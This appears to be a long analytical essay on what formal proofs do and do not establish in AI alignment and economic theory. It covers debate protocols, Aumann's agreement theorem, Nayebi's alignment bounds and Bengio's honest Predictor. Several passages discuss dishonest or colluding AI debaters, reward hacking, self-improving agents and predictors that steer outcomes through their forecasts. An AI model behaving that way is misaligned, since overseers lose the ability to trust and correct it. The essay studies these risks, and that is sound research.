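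Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human error as an open problem and ask whether debate could still work if the judge answers some questions wrongly. Irving returned to this problem in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Irving wrote that assumptions about humans should be sensible in advance and testable by experiment. A commenter asked how anyone could test an assumed error rate when many of the important questions have no source of correct answers. This is a good objection, but for some questions a team of experts with more time can produce better answers to compare with the ordinary rater's. That comparison would reveal careless mistakes but not errors that the experts share.

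The theorem also depends on Bob challenging Alice when she lies, because otherwise the verdict stands. *How to Avoid Debate* criticizes debate for assuming that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. The first criticism is too strong when applied to the 2023 theorem, which allows the dishonest debater to be far more powerful. The second seems right. The theorem proves that an honest Bob would usually win, but two copies of one model might miss the same error or learn not to challenge each other's errors.

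*How to Avoid Debate* proposes relying on a single AI system that proves its answers to a verifier. This removes the need for an honest opponent, but it is mathematically harder. The best-known theorems about such proofs don't carry over directly, because they stop being true when the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

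The 2023 theorem requires Alice to write out her whole argument. For a large program, she would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any possible criticism. The 2018 method of focusing on one disputed part takes much less work, but it has a weakness that researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose $x$ is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long, and Alice, who is debating Bob, claims that $x$ is prime. Both can run a quick test which shows that $x$ isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers below $x$ into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which. He has to guess, and Alice then divides the range he picked into ten more. If she is wrong about only one range in each division, Bob has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the right one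 five times in a row. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that arguments like this had arisen in practice without anyone trying to construct them.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. She earns more the further off his estimate is, and loses if she gets the direction wrong.

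In the example with one flaw hidden among ten parts, Bob can say that each part is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She can do better only by knowing something about where the flaw is. The proof constructs a strategy for Bob that queries Alice many times, so that on average she can't tell his estimates from the truth.

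This protection for Bob makes things difficult for an honest Alice. Suppose the conclusion requires all ten parts to be true, and they are. Bob can claim that exactly one part is false, which would make the conclusion false, and give each part a 90% chance of being true. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate for any part Alice could challenge is off by only 0.1.

The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is $\rho$-stable if an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in the probability of each part can cause an error of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ in the conclusion. For an argument that needs all ten parts, $\rho$ is 10. If any six of the ten are enough, $\rho$ is only 2, because Bob would have to claim that at least five parts fail together. When each part fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the average number of failures is $10\varepsilon$, so the probability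 that five or more fail is at most $2\varepsilon$.

An honest Alice can guarantee a payoff of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels. With five levels, this is 1/64 if $\rho$ is 2, but one millionth if $\rho$ is 10, which leaves very little reward to train on. A mathematical proof is a bad case because every step has to hold. A conclusion drawn from many studies may be a good case, and people who combine studies already test for something similar by removing one study at a time and checking whether the result changes.

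If the premise is false, the protocol mainly becomes less useful. An honest Bob can still, on average, beat a false argument that is unstable, so the protocol errs by rejecting some true arguments. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts at each level. For ten parts, this factor is about a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is fair only when $q$ is small.

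The main theorem in the first version was wrong because stability was defined through conditional probabilities (the probability of each part given the answers to earlier ones), which in effect prevented Bob's errors from being correlated. In the argument where any six parts are enough, suppose Bob makes each part 2% likely to fail. If failures are independent, the chance that five or more parts fail is less than one in a million. If Bob instead makes five randomly chosen parts fail together 4% of the time, each part still fails 2% of the time, but the conclusion fails 4% of the time. The new definition allows for correlated failures. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now coauthors.

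The same problem affects the first version's method for making arguments stable, which was to collect many independent pieces of evidence for each part and take a majority vote. The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out that if the pieces are even slightly correlated, thousands of them can be worth no more than a hundred independent ones. The July 2026 revision drops that theorem.

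The paper's acknowledgements credit Lean with rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of earlier proofs. Lean helped, but it did not prevent a false main theorem from appearing. A complete formalization would have prevented that, but it could not have shown whether people's arguments about real questions are stable.

### A theorem about expected utility

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean to formalize a famous theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem is about an agent that compares lotteries, such as a 30% chance of a car and a 70% chance of a holiday. If its preferences meet certain conditions, we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Li's version covers any finite number of outcomes and has four conditions:

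- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, and $q$ at least as much as $r$, then it likes $p$ at least as much as $r$.
- Independence: if it prefers $p$ to $q$, it still does after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if $q$ lies between $p$ and $r$, some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$ and another is worse.

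Li presents the result as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment work and says it will help people build systems that provably follow principles of rational choice.

The classical theorem gives little support for the first claim, because it doesn't determine which outcomes should have high utility. An agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to turn the world into paperclips can both meet all four conditions. Showing that an AI system meets them would establish that it pursues its goals consistently, which is worrying if the goals are bad.

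The theorem also doesn't show that any real agent meets its conditions. Li mentions the best-known counterexample, from Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. No utilities fit both choices, because the first implies that an 11% chance of \$1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of \$5 million, and the second implies the opposite. Researchers could test whether a language model meets the conditions by giving it the same choices.

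There is a more basic problem with the formal statement. Li's continuity condition, as printed in both English and Lean, applies whenever the agent likes $p$ at least as much as $q$, likes $q$ at least as much as $r$, and strictly prefers $p$ to $r$. This allows $q$ to be the same lottery as $p$. Suppose $p$ is a car for certain, $r$ is nothing, and the agent prefers the car. If we set $q = p$, continuity requires some $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1 with

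$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succ p,$$

where $\succ$ means "is strictly better than". So the agent must prefer some uncertain chance of a car to having the car for certain. But independence implies the opposite for every such $\alpha$:

$$p = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)p \succ \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r.$$

The two conditions contradict each other for any agent that strictly prefers one lottery to another. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries meets all four conditions, and the theorem correctly gives it the same utility for every outcome. The theorem is therefore nearly vacuous. The 1944 result is not in doubt, and the theorem is easy to repair by requiring continuity only when $p$ is strictly better than $q$ and $q$ is strictly better than $r$.

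Lean can accept every step of a proof from these conditions because the proof is valid. If Li had tried to prove that an agent who simply wants the car meets the four conditions, the attempt would have failed and exposed the mistake.

### Premises written as hypotheses

In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) study AI systems that repeatedly revise their own code. For several of their theorems, they also prove in Lean that something satisfies the premises. They wrote the paper with AI assistance and describe the formalization as a defence against derivations that an AI system might have made up.

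The main theorem assumes that quality has a maximum of 1 and that round $t$ raises expected quality by at least $\eta_t$. The total gain therefore cannot exceed the difference between 1 and the starting quality. If quality starts at 0.6, for example, a gain of 0.01 per round can last at most 40 rounds. The gain is an explicit hypothesis of the theorem, so readers can see that Lean has not established it for a real coding agent.

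In a companion result, quality grows without limit if gains never fall below some fixed amount. The paper sets a maximum quality of 1, so this result is vacuous in its setting and applies only to a measure of quality with no maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the maximum is an assumption, and that a truly open-ended goal would violate it.

They use these results to argue about safety rules that call for new tests mainly when a company retrains its model. They worry that an agent with a frozen model could still become more capable by rewriting its scaffold, the tools and instructions around the model. They assume that this is possible and that each model has a maximum quality no scaffold can exceed. They conclude that the agent levels off at or below that maximum, which nearly restates the second assumption. They say that Lean cannot check either assumption. They describe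 an experiment that could test the first by holding the model fixed and adding tools one at a time, but they haven't run it.

Under another theorem, a majority vote among agents gets every task right exactly when fewer than half of them fail on each task. This premise was tested on 30 agents, all built from one company's models, using 55 programming tasks. The theorem is true, but its premise was false for these agents. At least half of them failed on each of 23 tasks, including at least one that no agent solved.

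Trying to prove one of the work's conjectures in Lean also turned up a counterexample. The conjecture was that picking the best answer from several agents could beat the best single agent whenever no one agent could reach all the answers. In the counterexample, two agents can each reach only one answer, and their answers are different but equally good.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a model of human oversight published the same month, has a much narrower Lean check. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to override them. Customers can't easily see whether a provider's staff have this ability, but the provider could promise to pay several times the customer's loss if they fail. Bauer asks how large a promise courts would enforce. In the model, courts enforce more than plain compensation only if such promises separate good providers from bad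 ones, which they do only if people expect courts to enforce large promises.

Let $m$ be the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce. Courts then enforce a multiple of $D(m) = 1 + \lambda F(m)$, where $F(m)$ is the share of cases in which $m$ is large enough to separate providers and $\lambda$ is the most that courts will add. Suppose every case needs a multiple of at least 2, and $\lambda$ is 3. Courts enforce 1 if people expect less than 2, and 4 if they expect 2 or more. Expectations of 1 and 4 are therefore both self-fulfilling, and a market where people initially expect less than 2 stays below 2.

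Bauer checked in Lean that a self-fulfilling multiple always exists and that a market can't climb back over the dividing line by itself. Both proofs assume only that $D$ never falls as $m$ rises. Bauer notes that the check does not cover the condition for having more than one self-fulfilling multiple, the formula for which one lasts in the long run, or the estimates of how long recovery takes.

The abstract mentions an "axiom-free report", meaning that Lean listed no axioms behind the checked theorems. Such a report lists only declared axioms, so it omits the choice of $D$ and the premise that courts would treat the ability to override an AI system as an interest worth protecting. Bauer knows of no court that has done so and calls the model a conditional statement about what would follow if one did. Court decisions could eventually settle that premise.

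A May 2026 paper on alignment contracts explicitly separates what the kernel derives from the question of whether the result transfers to a deployed system.

### Which failures better tools can fix

In 2026, Lean's developers fixed soundness bugs, which are errors that could make the software accept an invalid proof. A second kernel, like the one that checked the Riemann hypothesis proof, can catch such errors, and Lean (2026) lists four separately written kernels and invites people to submit more. A kernel bug is also unlikely to invalidate the results above, since most of their proofs are short enough for a person to follow on paper.

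Faulty statements are a more common problem. In June 2026 an audit of five Lean benchmarks (collections of formal problems) reported 4,833 findings, of which mechanical checks certified 398, about 8%. A tool can certify a fault that has a formal consequence, as contradictory premises do. Anyone could turn the argument against Li's continuity condition into a short Lean proof that no agent with a strict preference meets the four conditions, and an automatic search might well find that proof.

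Other faults don't have this consequence. Nipkow's version of Arrow's independence condition was consistent, and his theorem was true and interesting, but it wasn't quite Arrow's theorem. A tool could show the two definitions side by side, or produce a voting method that satisfies only one of them, but someone who knows what Arrow meant still has to decide which is right.

Tools that list a theorem's axioms could also require its author to supply an example that satisfies its premises before accepting it. This would have caught Li's error only if the example had to be an agent with a strict preference, because an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries meets the four conditions. No such requirement would reveal the problem with the debate theorem's judge, because a judge whose answers are consistently wrong satisfies every premise of that theorem.

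## Economists formalize Aumann's agreement theorem, 2026

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". In 2026 Ruiz Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang formalized the theorem in Lean. Kominers is an economist at Harvard, and the others worked with Axiom Math, a startup whose AI system writes Lean proofs. They call the exercise "assumption accounting", which means using a formal proof to find which premises a conclusion needs.

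### The theorem and its short proof

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, stated the result in one sentence. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. The terms mean the following:

- A prior is the set of probabilities that a person gives to all possible states of the world before learning anything private. People with identical priors have a common prior.
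- A posterior is the probability that a person gives to an event after taking her private information into account.
- An information partition divides the possible states into groups, or cells. The person learns which cell contains the true state and nothing more.
- A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on forever.

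For example, someone draws one of nine numbered tickets from a hat. Maya learns whether the number is in the group 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Tom learns whether it is in the group 1–4 or 5–8, or is 9. Each then calculates the probability that the ticket is 3 or 4. If the ticket is 1, Maya's answer is 1/3 and Tom's is 1/2.

Each of them also knows the other's answer. Maya can tell that Tom's cell is 1–4. Tom can't tell whether Maya's cell is 1–3 or 4–6, but she would say 1/3 either way. So they know that they disagree. Their answers still aren't common knowledge, because Tom doesn't know that Maya knows his answer. He thinks the ticket might be 4, in which case Maya would have learned "4–6" and couldn't tell whether his answer was 1/2 or 0.

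Maya and Tom now announce their answers in turn. Maya says 1/3, which rules out 7, 8 and 9. Tom says 1/2, which rules out 5 and 6. If the ticket were 4, Maya would now be certain of it, so when she says 1/3 again, she rules out 4. Tom is left with 1, 2 and 3, and his answer becomes 1/3 too.

The proof uses the smallest set of states, $C$, that contains the true state and doesn't split any of Maya's or Tom's cells. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in $C$. At the start of the example, $C$ is all nine tickets, because Maya's and Tom's cells overlap in a chain, and at the end it is {1, 2, 3}.

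Suppose Maya's posterior for an event $E$ is $a$ everywhere in $C$. Since $C$ consists of whole cells of hers, $P_1, \dots, P_k$, the prior $\mu$ satisfies

$$\mu(E \cap C) = \sum_i \mu(E \cap P_i) = \sum_i a\,\mu(P_i) = a\,\mu(C),$$

so $\mu(E \mid C) = a$. If Tom's posterior is $b$ everywhere in $C$, the same sum over his cells gives $\mu(E \mid C) = b$. A single prior gives $\mu(E \mid C)$ a single value, so $a = b$.

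The forum post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* points out that common knowledge is a much stricter condition than it sounds. The most obvious way for two people to meet it is to tell each other everything they know, and then it's no surprise that they agree.

### Was the proof broken?

On 1 June 2026, Fortune covered the formalization in *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years*. It reported that Axiom Math's system had flagged an assumption that Aumann "stated but never actually proved". According to the story, almost every theorem built on his, including some behind the merger guidelines in federal antitrust cases, had rested on foundations that nobody had formally examined.

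This description is confused, since Aumann's theorem assumes that people share a prior and he did not need to prove it. Fortune (2026) now reports instead that Aumann never proved all of the "underlying structures". Kominers himself made a milder claim, telling the magazine that the proof was "implicitly relying on more than people realized" and that his colleagues had not been surprised.

The short proof above, for example, assumes without proving it that $C$ consists of whole cells of both partitions, and that the infinite "each knows that the other knows" definition picks out the same facts as the definition through $C$. It also needs every cell to have positive probability, because computing a posterior would otherwise mean dividing by zero. Aumann's one-sentence statement mentions none of this, and a lecturer can skip it without misleading anyone, but a Lean proof has to include it.

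The theorem still stands. Axiom Math's public code, *Agree to Disagree*, contains a complete Lean proof that the group tidied by hand. So the formalizers had filled in what an informal proof left out. Julian Blau's discovery about Arrow's theorem was far more serious, because he showed that the published statement was false. Axiom Math's chief executive, Carina Hong, quoted to Fortune a saying among Lean users that a proof is wrong if it cannot be formalized. That is too strong if "cannot" covers proofs that merely omit steps, since those will compile once somebody supplies the steps.

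Some of the hidden premises had also been in print for years. Lederman (2014) argued that Aumann's proof relies on several strong assumptions beyond those in the theorem's statement. It must be common knowledge that the two people have the same prior, that both update it by the standard rule, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that people update only on truths. Lederman showed that if we weaken any one of these assumptions in a natural way, people with a common prior can agree to disagree. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* corrected a more general agreement theorem claimed in 1989 by John Geanakoplos, the economist whose proof of Arrow's theorem Nipkow later had to repair.

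Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, give an example that shows why positive probability matters. Restated with four tickets, Maya and Tom both start out certain that the fourth will come up, but the second does. Maya learns that it is the second or third, and Tom learns that it isn't the fourth. Their common prior gave all of these possibilities a probability of zero, so it doesn't determine what they should believe next. If Maya becomes certain that it is the second ticket and Tom becomes certain that it is the third, each can be certain of the disagreement, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, despite their common prior.

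### One number in place of a prior

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has proved theorems about how quickly people can reach agreement, reported the Lean proof in his blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, after a Paris workshop marking the anniversary. In the comments, a reader named Michael Frank Martin called the formalization "very provocative". Aaronson asked what it had taught anyone, since people had understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior and that people with different priors can agree to disagree.

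Martin answered that a common prior is more than the theorem needs. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the two people's priors, it is enough that

$$\mu_1(E \mid C) = \mu_2(E \mid C).$$

The short proof shows why Martin is right, since it compares the two priors only in its last step. Suppose Tom thinks tickets 7, 8 and 9 are each ten times as likely as any other. His prior is very different from Maya's, but he still treats 1, 2 and 3 as equally likely, so the conversation goes as before and both end at 1/3. Suppose instead that he thinks ticket 3 is twice as likely as each of the others. His prior is now closer to Maya's, but he starts at 3/5 and ends at 1/2, while Maya stays at 1/3. If they know each other's priors, their disagreement is common knowledge.

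Another way to track assumptions is to check the axioms a proof relies on, which don't include hypotheses such as a common prior. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* describes an automatic test that flags any change in the axioms behind 56 definitions and theorems. The paper separately tracks where unproved trust assumptions enter.

But the weaker premise does very little to narrow the dispute about real people. When two people's posteriors are common knowledge, the first part of the proof shows that $\mu_1(E \mid C) = a$ and $\mu_2(E \mid C) = b$, even if their priors differ. Martin's condition requires these to be equal, which is the same as requiring the conclusion, $a = b$. The weaker theorem covers more pairs of people than Aumann's, but all the additional pairs already agree.

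The common prior is a more doubtful premise, but some economists defend it by arguing that rational people differ in their beliefs only because they have different information, so they must have had the same beliefs before anyone learned anything. This is a normative condition about rationality, and anyone who accepts it gets a surprising conclusion from Aumann's theorem. Nobody has a comparable reason to accept the single equation unless they already think the two people should agree about $E$.

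The equation helps locate a disagreement. Before Maya and Tom learn anything private, a researcher could ask each of them how likely the ticket is to be 3 if it is one of the first three. If their answers differ, even unlimited honest conversation may not bring them to agree. Differences over tickets 7, 8 and 9 don't matter.

Yang and Brandenburger, who worked by hand, chose a condition between the two. They require people to give the same probabilities to all events, not just $E$, conditional on the smallest event that both treat as possible information. This keeps some of the original argument, because it means that people in the same situation should form the same beliefs. They date earlier weakenings of the common-prior assumption to 1999 and 2013. Most of this was well understood before the formalization, which answers the question Martin asked at the end of his reply.

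Martin also noticed that, even with the equation, the two people must describe the world with the same set of possible states. If they divide the world up in incompatible ways, there may be no shared $C$ and so nothing to compare.

Weakening common knowledge itself seems more useful. Axiom Math's code includes a version in which people believe things with probability at least $p$ instead of knowing them. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that the posteriors can then differ by at most $2(1-p)$, so if $p$ is 0.99, the gap is at most 0.02. The posteriors therefore stay close when people are nearly certain, although the theorem still needs endless levels of belief about belief.

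Real people often continue to disagree in public, so at least one premise must be false for them. The economist Stephen Morris argued in 1995 that an assumption that rules out such disagreement will fail to explain important features of the world. Aaronson likewise concluded from his own theorems that attention should return to why priors differ. Lederman's results suggest that this conclusion is premature, since any of the other premises could be the false one. Another commenter asked whether two people could read the theorem, follow the procedure and agree on whether it will rain tomorrow. Aaronson replied that this will work if they share a prior, are perfectly honest and rational, and each knows all this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. He then asked how often those conditions hold in practice.

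### Checked proofs in economic theory

Axiom Math plans to build EconLib, a library of checked economic theory. A separate project, described in *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), is already much further along in checking whole papers. By July, its AI agents had formalized 20 papers on the border of economics and computer science and parts of 4 more, in nearly a million lines of Lean. Nikhil Garg of Cornell Tech co-wrote 14 of the 20 papers and says he hasn't written any of the Lean himself.

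Each paper in EconCSLib has a short file with its definitions and theorem statements but no proofs, so a reader can check what Lean has established without opening the rest. A report lists any assumption the agent had to add. For instance, one paper claims that a way of averaging product ratings strictly reduces their variance. The agent had to add the assumption that a product's chance of a good rating is strictly between 0 and 1, because there is no variance to reduce if every rating is good. Garg found no fatal mistakes, but found minor errors, unstated assumptions and true theorems with incorrect proofs.

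Language models also audit the library's statements. One that hasn't seen the paper translates the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, and another compares the result with the original. Garg warns that the judges may share the translators' mistakes. He reports that translation problems are the most common errors so far, and that a claim the agent should have proved sometimes ends up among the theorem's premises. People had reviewed only 10 of the 865 statements, all from one paper, and were uncertain about 2 of those 10.

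Someone must also check the library's definitions, including that of "convex", which one of the theorems uses. Garg admits that he can't easily tell whether the Lean definition of one well-known algorithm matches what economists mean by it. Another library of the same name, by Xiaohui Bei and colleagues, grows more slowly because human experts write its main definitions. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 formalized projects with a similar division of labour. Automatic checks exclude missing proofs and nonstandard axioms, and a separate review checks whether each statement matches what its authors say they proved.

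AI models can also look for errors without Lean. In June 2026 the economist Alexis Akira Toda gave several of them four published theory papers, each with an error that he had helped to find or correct. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?*, ChatGPT Pro did best and sometimes produced counterexamples and corrected proofs. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance. Some models may have seen the corrections in their training data, which would inflate their results. Four papers is a small sample, and newer models may well do better, but Toda's conclusion that a competent person with a good model can outperform current peer review is already a reason to change how journals work.

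*AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports on a larger check of papers from across economics. AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers that five leading journals had accepted in 2026. One in ten contained at least one grave error.

In Markus' Academy's *AI for Economic Theorists & Mathematicians Mini-Series* (2026), the Princeton economist Pietro Ortoleva says that a mathematician tries to prove a conjecture, whereas an economic theorist tries to illustrate a mechanism. The theorist moves back and forth between assumptions and proofs until defensible assumptions lead to the insight she was after. AI speeds up each round. Ortoleva recommends asking it to act as a hostile referee, or to say which assumption would make a false statement true.

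Ortoleva's account seems accurate. It suggests that easier proofs could make Pfleiderer's old complaint about bank models more pressing, because an AI system may need only an afternoon to make almost any conclusion provable by adding an assumption.

Axiom Math's founders hope that EconLib will change how American courts use economics. Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law and Economics, uses Lean and told Fortune that such a library would "absolutely" help him. But he said, in remarks reprinted in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht on AI, EconLib, and the Future of Economic Theory*, that the big antitrust disputes "aren't about proving results in a model." They are about which products belong to a market and which firms compete in it. Suppose two companies that want to merge make 60% of premium ice cream but only 6% of frozen desserts. A theorem about dominant firms would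 apply in the premium ice cream market but not in the frozen dessert market, and the lawyers would argue about which market is the right one.

### Nayebi's bounds without a common prior

Aran Nayebi, whose corrigibility theorems assume a single human overseer, has also used Aumann's framework to study alignment with many people. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) treats alignment as a conversation among $N$ agents, some human and some AI, about $M$ objectives. Each objective gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1. The agents succeed if, with high probability, every pair's expected scores are within $\varepsilon$ of each other on every objective.

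The agents don't need a common prior at the start. They exchange messages that reveal private information until some common prior would fit all their posteriors. With $N$ agents and $D$ possible states, this takes at most on the order of $N^2D$ messages per objective. They can then use Aaronson's method for agents who share a prior.

Nayebi's lower bounds limit how cheap such a conversation can be. In the worst case, any method at all needs on the order of

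$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits of communication. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable. If we ignore the constant that such bounds leave out, 10 agents who want to agree to within 0.01 on 5 objectives need about 3,300 bits, or 330 yes-or-no answers each. With a million objectives, they need about 66 million answers each, which is easy for computers and hopeless for people. The cost becomes astronomical only if the number of objectives does.

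So the bound supports Nayebi's advice to pick a short list of values, but it doesn't show how many separate objectives human values contain. It is also a worst-case bound, which means that some objectives and priors make agreement this hard. If many of the million objectives depend on the same few considerations, agents may be able to settle them together. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Nayebi wrote that full-value alignment "can be" intractable, which is closer to what he proved.

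A second bound adds the distance between the agents' priors, $\nu$, to the logarithm. Since $\nu$ is at most 1, this at most doubles the bound when $\varepsilon$ is 1/2 or less. A third bound replaces $\nu$ with $D\nu$ and can be far larger. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, then $D$ is $2^{100}$, and no conversation could be long enough. But this bound covers only methods in which the agents first construct a common prior over all the states, so a method that skips this step could avoid it. The bound also assumes that each bit changes the probabilities of messages by at most a fixed factor and that the agents' information overlaps in a particular pattern.

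Nayebi assumes that the agents reason perfectly, send honest messages and know each other's information partitions. These idealizations strengthen a lower bound, because if perfect reasoners need a lot of communication to agree, ordinary people presumably do too. The premise that alignment requires agents to agree on their estimates matters more. Two people who put the chance of rain at 40% and 60% may both take an umbrella. Nayebi notes that his framework can also cover agreement about the best action if we define the objectives that way, so the amount of communication needed depends partly on what we ask the agents to agree about. The factor $N^2$ comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree, which a developer whose model follows a published set of rules may not need.

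Nayebi's other main conclusion is that reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by doing something its designers didn't want, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and agents have limited computing power. The theorem behind this considers two agents whose priors differ by only $\nu$ and who learn about each other's priors by drawing random samples. They need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples to notice the difference. In the case Nayebi constructs, $\nu$ shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows. With 20 states, the agents would need on the order of $e^{20}$ samples, or about 485 million.

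If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million cases, 1,000 random tests will miss it 99.9% of the time. But to exploit it, a system must also reach that situation much more often than chance would take it there, and the theorem doesn't establish whether training produces such a system. The bound also applies only to testers who sample at random. Nayebi recommends searching deliberately for the cases where a failure would be worst, which could find the dangerous situation much sooner.

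He calculates that even two agents with limited computing power, a common prior and very loose standards of agreement might need more steps to agree than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper bound for one particular method, so that many steps are enough, but it doesn't rule out another method that needs only a few thousand.

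## Theorems about what training produces, 2026

Turner and colleagues counted the goals an agent might have, and Nayebi specified his agent's goals, but neither derived the goals from training. In 2026, researchers tried to do this in two mathematical arguments. One concludes that a certain way of training a predictor is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system. The other concludes that varied reinforcement learning, which companies already use, may favour systems that reason about how to get reward. Both arguments depend on how common a kind of behaviour is before training and how much training increases it.

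### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would only estimate probabilities. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at the nonprofit LawZero. He and his colleagues trace the danger in current AI to "implicit agency", or goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for answers that people approve of.

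The Predictor would learn from a fixed dataset that labels every record as either a fact or a claim somebody made. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts, and everything else counts as a claim. For example, the dataset would record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed the Earth is accelerating upward, but not that it is. During training, the Predictor would also have to estimate whether each claim is true, since its truth might explain why somebody made it.

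The target for all these estimates is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives from a prior and the dataset. A Predictor is "honest" in this framework if it reports the posterior regardless of what its answer will cause. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for instance because the data are poor.

A guardrail then decides which answers to release. For each answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the odds of a designated harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase is above a threshold, ordinary code withholds the answer.

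### Consequence invariance

The central requirement is that training never favours a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Training may teach it to forecast consequences, including harmful ones, but may not reward, rank or select it for causing them. The requirement also applies outside the training code, so a company would break it by releasing two versions and keeping the one whose forecasts had better effects.

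Bengio and colleagues express the idea as a symmetry. A shuffle $\sigma$ rearranges possible futures while leaving the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Write $\sigma Q$ for the Predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer the shuffled question. An objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if, for every shuffle,

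$$J(\sigma Q) = J(Q).$$

Suppose the prior treats two election candidates exactly alike, and the objective includes a bonus for forecasts that help the first one win. If we swap the candidates' names, a Predictor that earned the bonus loses it, so $J$ changes and the objective fails the test. The posterior passes because shuffles don't affect the prior or the data.

Accuracy alone wouldn't rule out steering. In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a number line, and the published forecast influences which way it moves. If the Predictor publishes a 70% chance of a step to the right, that becomes the true chance, and the same is true of any figure from 25% to 75%. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker by choosing which of these accurate forecasts to publish.

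In this example, swapping left and right is a shuffle, so the chances an invariant Predictor publishes for a step to the right at positions 3 and −3 must add up to 100%. To steer the marker to 5 from both positions, it would have to publish something like 70% at each, because both are to the left of 5, and invariance forbids that. It can still publish 70% at −3 and 30% at 3, which steers the marker to 0. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has.

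The paper requires the objective and the training process to be invariant, so training steps must be equally likely before and after a shuffle. It doesn't require this of every Predictor along the way, since a half-trained one will make lopsided errors. The paper calls this a strong requirement that is hard to test from a system's answers. A real neural network will probably meet it only approximately, because what it learns from sentences about heads need not carry over exactly to sentences about tails.

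### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with a perfect objective, training stops before it reaches the exact minimum, and it might stop at a dangerous Predictor. The main theorem limits the probability of this. It groups Predictors into bands with about the same loss, which is the value of the training objective, and uses two quantities:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, if we pick Predictors at random in the way that training initializes them.
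- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

At every step $t$ of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor at step } t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If the share in every band is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$ after training, so is the average over all the bands. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a trillion, the bound is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

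The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm requires coordinated dishonesty. A plan with many steps succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger of each step, and its answers must be consistent with each other and with a cover story. Suppose a Predictor gets 10 answers wrong out of 1,000, and a disaster requires errors on 10 particular questions. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 questions from 1,000, and only one of them is the set that allows the disaster.

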